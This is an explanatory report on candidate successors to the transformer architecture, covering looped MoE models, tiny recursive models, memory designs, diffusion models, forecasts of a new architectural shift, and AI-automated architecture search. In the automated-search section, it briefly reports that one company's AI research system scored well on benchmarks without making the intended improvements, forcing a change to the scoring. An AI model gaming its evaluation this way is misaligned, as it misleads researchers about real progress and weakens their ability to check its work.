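*SMELT* (2026), from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ByteDance, removes this handicap by using mixtures of experts. The looped model runs the middle half of its layers twice. To pay for the second pass, the researchers made every layer narrower, and they added experts to restore the lost parameters. They also adjusted the attention heads to keep the KV cache almost the same size. One matched pair looked like this:

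| | Ordinary model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|
| Layers stored | 12 | 12 |
| Layers run per token | 12 | 18 |
| Numbers per token vector | 1,280 | 1,056 |
| Experts per layer | 192 | 288 |
| Total parameters | 3.87 billion | 3.89 billion |
| Training FLOP per token | 1.33 billion | 1.37 billion |

The researchers then trained such pairs at four sizes, up to 54 billion parameters, and fitted a separate scaling law to each design. The exponents were 0.250 for the looped models and 0.237 for the ordinary ones. At 10^20 FLOP, looping saved 6.8 to 10.0 percent of training compute, depending on how sparse the models were. At 10^21 FLOP it saved 14.7 to 18.0 percent, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.2. The looped models also did better on benchmarks than expected from their lower loss alone, and gained most on code.

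This is the best evidence that one of the newer designs steepens the curve, but the change is small. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the gain by about 1.1, compared with at least 2.1 for the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Extending the lines to 10^22 FLOP gives a saving of about 20 to 24 percent, but for two of the three sparsity levels the uncertainty range runs from zero to about 50 percent. The researchers trained each model only once and chose the loop's position and length at a single small size.

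Other groups have had similar results. *SMELT* cites one team that found looped models better at 3 and 9 billion parameters. Another team it cites trained models of 6 and 20 billion parameters for equal time and also got the best results with two passes. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (October 2026) reports that the benefits persist as models grow. Looping only the middle layers worked best when compute was limited, while looping all the layers could reach a lower loss when compute was unlimited.

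At equal compute, using more than two loops doesn't seem to help much more. In the SMELT tests, three or four loops did worse than two because the layers had to be even narrower. *Truncate or Not?* (2026), another October study, fits a scaling law in which the benefit of additional loops has an upper limit. It also examines skipping the backward pass for the early loops during training, which saves two thirds of those loops' compute but makes the gradient less accurate.

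A model that always loops twice still has a fixed depth, so Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem still applies to it. Its advantage is more depth for the same compute. Models that can loop many times come closer to the original aim, and later training can improve them further. Le and colleagues' method, RLTT, uses the reward for a correct answer to improve the predictions at every pass instead of only the last. It raised the score of a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters on a set of mathematics problems from 71.6 to 86.0 percent. The architecture stayed the same, so the gain came from the training method.

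Looping is one of several possible explanations for GPT-6 Astra's jump in scores without written reasoning.

### Tiny models that solve puzzles

The Singapore laboratory Sapient introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in June 2025. The model drew wide attention because it did well on abstract puzzles with only 27 million parameters. One of its two networks updates quickly and works on details, while the other updates less often and guides the first. An outer loop feeds the result back in so that the model can refine its answer.

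Sapient reported a score of 41 percent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few coloured grids. The organisation behind the test then ran the model on hidden puzzles. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* gives scores of 32 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. It also tests where the performance came from:

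- An ordinary transformer of the same size, put in place of the two networks, came within about 5 points of HRM without any tuning. HRM also used more compute.
- A single refinement by the outer loop added 13 points, and going from one loop to eight doubled the score.
- Training only on the examples that come with the test puzzles, without any other puzzles, reduced the score from 41 to 31 percent.

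The two-speed design therefore contributed little. Most of the gain came from refining answers during training and from training on the examples for each puzzle. The model identifies puzzles by codes it learned in training, so it can't attempt a new puzzle without more training.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified the design into the Tiny Recursive Model, a single two-layer network with about 7 million parameters. It works with the question x, a current answer y and a set of working notes z, all in the form of numbers:

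1. It updates the notes z six times, using the question, the answer and the old notes.
2. It uses the new notes to update the answer y.
3. It repeats both steps three times, which makes one round of improvement, and runs up to 16 rounds.

This model scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2. It solved 87 percent of very hard Sudokus, compared with HRM's 55 percent. Much of that difference came from how the error signal was sent back through the network in training. When Jolicoeur-Martineau sent it back only through the last updates, as HRM does, the score fell to 56.5 percent. Doubling the number of layers also lowered the score, from 87 to 79.5 percent, probably because a bigger network overfits a training set of only 1,000 Sudokus.

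The paper won first prize in the contest's paper awards, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) attributes a substantial part of the model's score to running it on many altered copies of each puzzle and taking a vote. The model's 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2 was better than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 4.9 percent in 2025, but general models such as GPT-6 Astra have since scored far higher.

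Recurrence seems to help with problems that need many dependent steps. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (September 2026), models that repeatedly refined their Sudoku solutions beat those that didn't. On mazes, the solution changed little after the first update, because the whole maze is visible from the start.

### From puzzles to language

Sapient then applied the same idea to text. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 40 billion unique tokens for about $1,500. It scored 60.7 on MMLU and was competitive with open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters trained with 96 to 432 times as much compute.

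The comparison with those models mixes several changes. Wang and colleagues trained on pairs of questions and answers instead of ordinary web text, counted only the errors in the answers, and let every token in the question attend to the whole question. They also tested some of these changes separately, with equal compute:

| Design | Training | MMLU | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Predict questions and answers | 40.6 | 48.4 |
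| Transformer | Predict answers only | 47.7 | 69.8 |
| Transformer | Same, with full view of the question | 53.2 | 75.1 |
| HRM | Predict questions and answers | 43.7 | 66.2 |
| HRM | Predict answers only | 50.6 | 79.9 |
| HRM | Same, with full view of the question | 60.7 | 84.5 |

On MMLU, the two changes in training raised the transformer's score by 12.6 points, and the new architecture then added 7.5. Every model in the table was trained on question-and-answer pairs, so the table doesn't show how much the choice of data contributed. It may have contributed a lot, because these pairs resemble the tests.

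The remaining gain from the architecture looks real at this size. A 3-billion-parameter transformer trained with about the same compute scored 56.7 on MMLU, four points below HRM. The Tiny Recursive Model did worse than HRM in the same study, and its training became unstable at 1 billion parameters. However, Wang and colleagues report HRM at only two sizes, 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, which is too few to measure how performance changes with size. *LoopVL* (2026) used their public code and data to pretrain its own language model for work with images. This shows that others can use the design, but it does not repeat the comparison with transformers.

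### Memory that trains while the model reads

The recurrent layers in Kimi K3 already learn a little as they read, because each token changes their state by one step of gradient descent. Titans, a Google design, extends this idea by replacing the matrix in such a layer with a small neural network. Leaving out some refinements, the update for each token is

M_t = M_{t−1} − θ_t ∇ℓ(M_{t−1}; k_t, v_t)

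M stands for the weights of the memory network, and ℓ is its error in returning the value v_t for the key k_t. The gradient ∇ℓ shows how to change the weights to reduce that error, and θ_t sets the size of the change. A fact the memory already holds produces almost no error, so it barely changes the weights, while a surprising fact changes them a lot. Because the memory is a network with several layers, it can store more complicated relations than a matrix of the same size, but each update takes more computation.

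Nested Learning, a later Google proposal, uses several memories that change at different speeds. In its HOPE model, fast parts adapt to the current text and slower parts change less often, which should protect older knowledge from being overwritten. Google compared HOPE with transformers and recurrent networks of the same size, up to about 1.3 billion parameters. *The Post-Transformer Era* says that the design hasn't yet been proven at a much larger scale and that nobody has solved how to choose what to keep in long-term memory.

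Tests of this kind mostly measure prediction and recall within one text. They give little evidence about whether a model can get better at a job over weeks of use, which is the larger promise. To test that, researchers would have to give the model a long series of related tasks, clear its context between them, and compare it with a transformer that can look up its own notes.

### One store of knowledge for all layers

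In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own feed-forward network, and researchers generally think these networks hold most of the model's factual knowledge. If an early layer fails to retrieve a fact that is stored only there, later layers can't retrieve it. The model has to generate another token and start again from the first layer.

*Intern-S2-Mobius* (2026), a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a design that joins all the feed-forward networks into one large memory that every attention layer can use. Larger versions divide this memory into blocks and use only a few for each token, like a mixture of experts. The design also passes information from step to step as lists of numbers, and it can produce several tokens at once. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in Transformers* (2025) had already proposed a knowledge base shared by all layers.

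The laboratory's two main results come from different models. The first comes from a model with 7 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active, trained from scratch on a trillion tokens. It matched the MMLU score of a similar transformer while using 62.6 percent as much data. If both models needed the same compute per token, that is a compute-equivalent gain of 1.6, which would be a large improvement for a single change. But the result covers only one model size and one benchmark, and MMLU tests factual knowledge, where a shared memory should help most. According to the report, the large shared memory also makes each pass through the model less efficient.

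The second result is the nearly fourfold increase in speed. The laboratory converted Alibaba's 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to the new design, trained it on another trillion tokens, then fine-tuned it and applied reinforcement learning. The new model averaged 67.9 on nine general benchmarks, against 65.1 for Qwen3.5, though it did worse on two of them. It was faster mainly because it generated fewer tokens. On one algebra question, it used 516 tokens and Qwen3.5 used 2,364, almost half of which went to repeating and checking its work.

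Shorter reasoning is useful, but the new architecture may not have caused it. The baseline is the released Qwen3.5, which did not have the additional training, and reinforcement learning can also teach an ordinary transformer to write less. The new model's average on three scientific benchmarks rose from 18.2 to 52.1, probably more because of new training data than because of a shared memory. Giving an unconverted copy of Qwen the same additional training would show how much the architecture contributed.

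The developers hope for gains beyond speed. According to 机器之心, the new design did twice as well as a transformer on toy tasks that require combining separate facts. The article compares the change to the move from recurrent networks to transformers, because both replace a chain of connections with direct ones. But the evidence for the transformer was much stronger in 2017, because it beat the best published translation systems.

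### Dragon Hatchling

The AI company Pathway bases its Dragon Hatchling design on connections between brain cells. When one artificial neuron becomes active shortly after another, the link between them grows stronger, and these links are the model's working memory. This is mathematically close to linear attention, but with a much larger memory matrix and few neurons active at once.

Pathway reported in 2025 that the design matched GPT-2-style transformers of the same size, from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and improved with size at a similar rate. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so this is a weak baseline, and the results give no reason to expect the design to gain more from added size than transformers do.

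A successor, BDH-CQ, followed in August 2026. It has 150 million parameters and reasons without writing words. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reports that, in tests on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, it cost up to 11 times less to run than a leading OpenAI model. A small specialised model should be cheaper to run than a large general one, so the saving doesn't show that the architecture is better. A transformer with the same size and training would be a fairer comparison.

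In an interview with Lorica (2026), *What Comes After Transformers?*, Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, argues more broadly that transformers are badly suited to dealing with time and learning from experience, and that written reasoning is an add-on. Puzzle scores are weak evidence for that claim. An agent that improves at long tasks as it gains experience would be better evidence.

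### Diffusion and joint embeddings

Two other families often listed as possible successors mainly change what a network learns to predict, and both can be built with transformers.

A diffusion language model starts with a text in which every token is hidden or scrambled and improves the whole text over several rounds. LLaDA, an open model from 2025 with 8 billion parameters, is a transformer without the mask that hides later tokens. In each round it predicts every missing token and keeps the predictions to which it assigns the highest probability. Two tokens filled in during the same round may not fit together. In a city's name, for example, it might choose "Los" for the first word and "York" for the second.

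The main attraction of diffusion models is speed. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example needs 17.5 milliseconds to read its weights for each token, so writing 1,000 tokens one at a time takes about 17.5 seconds. A diffusion model of the same size that needed 50 rounds would read its weights only 50 times, but it would process all 1,000 positions in every round. That arithmetic would take about 0.14 seconds a round, or 7 seconds in total, making the diffusion model about 2.5 times as fast.

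That advantage disappears on a busy server. The ordinary model can write about 125 such texts together in the same 17.5 seconds, while the diffusion model would need about 15 minutes. The diffusion model takes less time when it works on shorter blocks of text or uses fewer rounds.

*The Post-Transformer Era* also cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who argues that models that write one token at a time can't plan. Reasoning models weaken this argument, since they can draft a plan, find a mistake and start again before they answer.

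LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding world model. It hides part of an image or video and predicts a summary of the missing part, as a list of numbers, instead of every pixel. This lets the network ignore unpredictable details, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. Training needs a safeguard to stop the network from giving every input the same summary, which would make prediction trivial. Meta's V-JEPA 2, a 2025 video model with about 1.2 billion parameters, uses transformers both to make the summaries and to predict them.

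Diffusion and joint-embedding models are hard to place on the scaling curves for language models, because the usual diffusion training objective gives only an upper bound on the loss and joint-embedding models don't predict tokens. If either succeeds, it would count more as a change in training method, or as a new axis, than as a successor to the transformer.

### The evidence for each architecture

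| Design | Largest model | Matched with a transformer? | Slope measured? | Repeated by others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped mixture of experts (SMELT) | 54 billion parameters | Yes, in compute, parameters and cache | Yes, slightly steeper | Similar gains at 3 to 20 billion |
| HRM on puzzles | 27 million | In parameters, by ARC Prize | No | Yes, but the two-speed design added little |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million on puzzles, 1 billion on text | On text, in compute | No | Tried on text by Sapient, unstable at 1 billion |
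| HRM-Text | 1 billion | Yes, in compute | No | Code and data reused, no known repeat of the comparison |
| Titans and HOPE | About 1.3 billion | In size | No | None known at larger scale |
| Mobius | 7 billion from scratch, 35 billion converted | Only the 7-billion model | No | None known |
| Dragon Hatchling | 1 billion | In size, with a GPT-2-style model | Similar, by Pathway's account | None known at larger scale |

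## How likely is another shift as large as the transformer?

A simple base rate gives about a 30 percent chance of another architectural shift as large as the transformer within five years, but this is only a starting point because it rests on a single past case. Some well-known researchers expect a successor to the transformer and are looking for one, while others think more scale and better training will be enough to keep improving performance for now. AI systems can already run parts of the search for new architectures by themselves, but an advantage that grows with compute is easy to miss in small experiments.

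### Altman's bet

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known prediction in February 2026 at TreeHacks, a student hackathon at Stanford. Asked which area of AI was as underrated as OpenAI had been in 2016, he bet that there was another architecture to find that would bring as big a gain as transformers did over LSTMs. He said that models were finally smart enough to help find it, but did not claim that OpenAI had already found it.

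The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, took the bet as an admission that larger language models will not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and apply knowledge at least as well as people. That doesn't fit the rest of the talk, in which Altman told second-year students they would "graduate into a world with AGI in it", according to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026). He seems to have expected a new architecture to add to present progress, with present models helping to develop it.

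At another Stanford event, Altman said that betting against the scaling of language models "feels quite misguided", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. He thought the data clearly supported more scaling, but conceded that language models were still much worse than people at very long tasks that need a lot of judgement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently made similar remarks.

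Altman's two positions are compatible, because transformers can keep improving with scale even if an undiscovered architecture would improve faster. Neither position is very strong evidence, though. OpenAI needs investors to believe that its data centres will pay off, and both predictions encourage that belief.

The Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* gives a reason a successor to the transformer might not come soon, even if one exists. Laboratories need a new paradigm when more compute stops improving the old one's results. Language models still improve with scale, so a company has little reason to risk a large training run on something else. If scaling stalled, the post predicts a few months of confusion while laboratories tried existing proposals, and then progress would resume where it left off.

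The first half of this argument is more convincing than the second. Moonshot and Alibaba moved to hybrid models while scaling was still working, but they could measure the savings on long texts before committing to a large run. A design whose only benefit appeared at the largest scale would be much harder to justify. The few months assumed in the second half may be optimistic, because most existing proposals have never had a matched test at even moderate size.

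Surveys don't settle the matter either. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published one in 2025 in which 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. But "current approaches" covers training methods as well as architecture. And someone who doubts that scaling will produce AGI can still expect scaling to drive the next large improvement.

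### Who is looking for a successor

In June 2026 OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, who co-authored the 2017 transformer paper and helped bring mixture of experts to language modelling. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, announced him as head of architecture research, according to 虎嗅网's *AI传奇诺姆·沙泽尔离开谷歌加入OpenAI，曾为Transformer作者和Gemini负责人* (2026).

Shazeer's job at OpenAI covers both new architectures and further development of the transformer, 龙 reports in *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI，被誉为“Transformer之父*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The appointment shows that OpenAI thinks architecture is worth an expensive researcher's time, but not that it expects to abandon the transformer. Kahn (2026) notes in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* that Shazeer had not said publicly why he was leaving Google, so his move doesn't show whether he expects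 the transformer to be replaced.

Jerry Tworek, a former OpenAI researcher, has made a clearer break. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, he complains that all the major laboratories are optimising the same transformer technology and that a company like OpenAI no longer has room for risky fundamental research. His new company, Core Automation, wants to develop learning algorithms that go beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning, and architectures that scale better than transformers. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* describes a plan to start by automating the company's own research. These are still only aims, and a start-up has to promise something its larger rivals aren't doing.

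Llion Jones, another co-author of the 2017 paper and a founder of the Japanese company Sakana AI, said in October 2025 that he was sick of transformers and would spend much less time on them. He worried that competition and investor pressure had narrowed the field so much that researchers could miss the next breakthrough. His criticism of how researchers search could be right even if no better architecture exists.

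In *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Dubach gives a more technical reason to expect a successor. He argues that the transformer's worst properties follow from mathematical lower bounds, so better data or engineering can't remove them. But the bounds on how much computation attention needs rest on conjectures, one of which (SETH) has since been refuted, and the limits on what a transformer can compute loosen when it writes out its working. Even an unconditional bound would only prove that the transformer has a limitation, not that another design could avoid it and still predict text as well.

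### The Frankle–Rush wager

The researcher Jonathan Frankle publicly bet another researcher, Sasha Rush, that a "Transformer-like model" would still lead on most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027.

The bet prompted forecasts on two sites. On the forecasting site Metaculus, two users posted nearly the same question in 2024. Forecasters there put the transformer's chances at 72 percent by October 2024 (13 forecasters), 90 percent in February 2025 (16), and 98 percent in November 2025 (19). On Manifold, where people trade with play money, traders in the market *Is attention all you need?* put the chances at only 64 percent in April 2026.

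The Metaculus forecast rose partly because less time remains before the question's deadline. One Manifold trader said they dropped a bet against the transformer because they expected researchers to mostly give up searching for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead. The lower probability on Manifold may reflect doubt about the wording as much as doubt about the transformer, since the Manifold question doesn't define "Transformer-like".

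Mixture-of-experts models seem to count as transformers. A commenter on Manifold reports that Rush said, in effect, that such a model is a transformer as long as its experts are. Another commenter asked about Jamba, an early hybrid of attention and Mamba layers, and was told that a combination counts if the added parts wouldn't be breakthroughs on their own. People could easily disagree about whether a part meets that test.

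Whether Kimi K3 is a transformer depends on the definition. Most of its attention layers are recurrent, so a judge who counted layers with a softmax would say no. Under the rules of a second market, Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, a transformer is any model in which attention, including linear attention, does most of the mixing between tokens. K3 would qualify because its recurrent layers use Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention. A hybrid built mostly from Mamba-2 layers might not qualify, even though Mamba-2 is closely related to linear attention. Much of the difference between the two is in their names and the research traditions they came from.

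With less than four weeks left, Frankle will very probably win. Nearly all large models with public designs keep some attention layers, and nobody outside the companies knows enough about the leading closed models to show that they have none.

Rush could win even if no one had found a steeper scaling line. A judge might rule that hybrids are a different architecture, and the line for Kimi Linear, a hybrid, ran nearly parallel to that of full attention. Frankle would still win if a looped transformer had a much steeper line, although that would be a real shift. So 98 percent for the transformer does not mean a 2 percent chance of a shift.

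### One case in fourteen years

The history of the field gives a more direct estimate, though a crude one. Between 2012, when the data used by Ho and colleagues begin, and 2026, one new architecture clearly and substantially steepened the scaling line for language models. That is a rate of one in 14 years. If such events arrive at random at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in the next t years is

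1 − e^(−t/14)

For five years this comes to 30 percent, and for ten years to 51 percent.

Astral Codex Ten gets a similar answer from Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer has gone nine years without an equally important successor, so the median wait for one is another nine years, with a 25 percent chance of one within three. Under the usual form of the rule, the chance of no successor after t more years is 9/(9 + t), which gives a 36 percent chance of one within five years.

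Agreement between the two methods is less reassuring than it looks, since both use the same event. Other reasonable ways of counting move the answer a good deal:

| What to count | Chance within five years |
|---|---|
| The transformer, since the LSTM appeared in 1997 | 16% |
| The transformer, since 2012 | 30% |
| Lindy's law, from 2017 | 36% |
| The transformer and residual connections, since 2012 | 51% |

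Residual connections are a doubtful case because they came from image recognition and nobody fitted a scaling exponent to them at the time. But they made additional depth useful, and it would be odd for a count of important architectural changes to depend on whether someone had measured their scaling.

Even with the 14-year window fixed, a single event barely constrains the rate. The standard 95 percent interval runs from 0.025 to 5.6 events per 14 years, which implies a five-year chance of anywhere from about 1 percent to 86 percent. Including the transformer in the count also tends to make the estimate too high, because people are asking about the next such shift precisely because the transformer was so important. A count that starts just after the transformer has no events in nine years.

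The rate of such shifts probably isn't constant. Astral Codex Ten argues that Lindy's law should overestimate the wait, because growth in the number of researchers usually makes up for the easiest ideas being found first, and AI research has grown very fast, with AI systems now contributing. But far more people have worked on architectures in the nine years since 2017 than in the nine before, and they have not yet produced another step as large as the transformer. The retests by Narang, Zhao and their colleagues found mostly small gains or none, though few of those tests would have detected a step that large, because they reused the transformer's settings and didn't compare slopes.

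The answer also depends on how large a change has to be. The switch from LSTMs to transformers produced a gain that at least doubled with every tenfold increase in compute. The corresponding factor is at most about 1.26 for mixture of experts, about 1.1 for looped layers, and about 1.06 for the residual-stream change that Chen and colleagues tested. Separate gains rarely multiply perfectly, but if these three did, the combined factor would be roughly 1.5. So a developer could get a fair part of the way to a transformer-sized change by combining smaller ones, without anyone announcing a successor to the transformer.

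A discovery also takes time to affect the best models. Astral Codex Ten points out that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and argues that a successor would spread faster because the chips for a large run already exist. That seems right about the chips, but mixture of experts was applied to language modelling in 2017, and it took years of work on routing and communication before most of the largest open models used it. An architecture that drives performance in 2031 may well have been published already, and one discovered in 2030 could easily be too late to affect that year's models.

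### Does more compute make a successor easier to find?

A new design has to beat a transformer that researchers have spent years tuning, so a 1.2-fold gain may not show up. Forethought argues that if a design's advantage grows with scale, more compute makes it easier for that design to win. For example, suppose nobody had invented the transformer until someone built a very bad version in 2026. It might be only 100 times as efficient as an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, but the inventor would almost certainly notice. On this view, larger experiments partly replace research taste, the ability to guess from small results which ideas will matter.

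Suppose a successor to the transformer is equally efficient at 10^19 FLOP and gains on it as fast as the early transformer gained on the LSTM, by a factor of 2.1 for each tenfold increase in compute. At 10^22 FLOP, the successor would be about nine times as efficient. Moonshot used more compute than that for each model in its Kimi Linear comparison, so a company that tried such a design at that scale would find a gain too large to attribute to tuning.

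No developer has published another architecture with a gain as large as the transformer's. Perhaps nobody has thought of the right design, or perhaps it matches the transformer only at scales where few people can afford to experiment. Researchers may also have tried it with the wrong settings and missed the gain, as happened with the much smaller one that Chen and colleagues eventually found. A company could also have found such a design and kept it secret. Outsiders can't rule that out because the leading laboratories publish so little, but open models were close to closed ones in the summer of 2026, which makes a secret ninefold advantage harder to believe.

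Forethought's argument has two sides if compute stops growing, for instance because of a chip shortage or a legal limit on training runs. One is that past progress looks slower when compute is held fixed. With a training budget of 10^18 FLOP, algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 13 months between 2017 and 2025, compared with about every 7 months as compute actually grew, and most of the progress at that fixed budget came from the transformer. If the future resembles that past, researchers with fixed compute shouldn't expect much progress.

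However, the past may be a poor guide. If each level of compute has its own set of useful algorithms, the number of good ideas that worked at 10^20 FLOP is weak evidence of how many would work at 10^27 or 10^32. Researchers who stopped scaling at a high level of compute might then have a large set of algorithms that they had barely explored. Forethought supports this partly by comparing human brains with those of other primates, which are similar in structure but smaller and can't do many of the same things. This comparison is suggestive at best, and the essay calls the whole question uncertain.

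The base rate for such shifts may be better measured against growth in compute than against time. Compute for frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and five more years at that pace would multiply it by about 3,000. If discoveries depend on reaching new scales, a slowdown in spending would delay them. A 30 percent estimate based on calendar time does not account for this.

### Can AI speed up the search?

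If AI doubled the rate at which researchers find such architectures, the formula above would give a 51 percent chance of finding one within five years, instead of 30 percent. So Altman's remark that models are now smart enough to help matters a lot, if true.

Google was already using automated search in 2019, when it produced the Evolved Transformer with a program that made random changes to a transformer, trained the variants on translation and made further variants from the best ones. Tay and colleagues found that its small advantage disappeared in larger models. In 2021, a similar search over lower-level operations produced Primer, another Google design. Its two main changes were squaring the output of the feed-forward network's nonlinear function and adding a short convolution after the queries, keys and values. Google reported that Primer matched the transformer's quality with between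 a quarter and a third of the training compute, a large saving if the result holds up elsewhere.

Both searches began with a transformer and ended with one, which is roughly what one should expect from a method that keeps small changes only when they help immediately. The step from LSTMs to transformers required several changes together. Removing only the recurrence from a translation model in 2016 would have left it with no reliable way to track word order, and a search of this kind would have discarded it before anyone added position encodings.

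Language models can in principle make bigger jumps, because they can read the literature and write a new design from scratch. ASI-Arch, a system that Chinese researchers presented in 2025, used language models to propose linear-attention designs, program them and analyse the results. It ran 1,773 experiments in about 20,000 GPU-hours, and the researchers counted 106 designs that beat their baselines. Each experiment took an average of 11 GPU-hours, or something like 10^19 FLOP on an H100. With that many attempts, some designs will come out ahead by luck, and a count of winners at small sizes doesn't measure their scaling slope.

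The clearest successes so far are in making existing designs run faster. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to rewrite programs and keeps the versions that score best, sped up one of the matrix operations used to train Gemini by 23 percent. That reduced Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. By Amdahl's law, the operation must have taken up only about 5 percent of the original training time. The saving was useful for a company that spends as much on computing as Google does, but it did not involve any change to Gemini's architecture.

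A newer result comes from Recursive Superintelligence, a company that wants AI systems to build their own successors. As Kahn describes it, the company's system proposes ideas, designs and runs experiments, and keeps what works. It got the best results to date on three benchmarks: training a small language model on a fixed budget, speeding up training, and optimising the low-level programs that run on graphics processors. On the last, it improved processing time by 18 percent across 235 tasks. The system also found ways to score well without making the improvements the researchers intended, so they had to change the scoring.

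The company says that its system does best when the goal is well defined, measurable and "quick enough to evaluate many times". A steeper scaling line can be measured, but not quickly. A design with a steeper line can perform worse than the old one in small runs, so an automated researcher that kept whatever did best at small scale could discard the design it was supposed to find.

AI's recent successes in mathematics don't carry over directly to architecture design, for much the same reason. A computer can check a finished proof with little computation, as it did with the new k-SAT algorithms. Researchers can test an architecture only by training it at several sizes, with settings that suit it.

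The most thorough version of the test that Wang and colleagues proposed takes about 10^22 FLOP per comparison. A search through 1,000 candidate designs would therefore take about 10^25 FLOP, or some 7 million hours on an H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost $14 million, far more than a university group could afford. A large laboratory could afford it, since the search would use only about 1 percent of the 10^27 FLOP that OpenAI would have needed to continue its earlier pretraining trend with GPT-5. The laboratory could also use AI systems for the tedious part, tuning each design separately.

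The search would still stop at 10^20 FLOP per model, because that is the largest budget in the test. A laboratory would then have a handful of designs with promising slopes, which it would have to extrapolate over several orders of magnitude of compute to reach the scale of a frontier model. Training one of them at 10^25 FLOP, to see whether its slope holds, would take as much compute as screening all 1,000.
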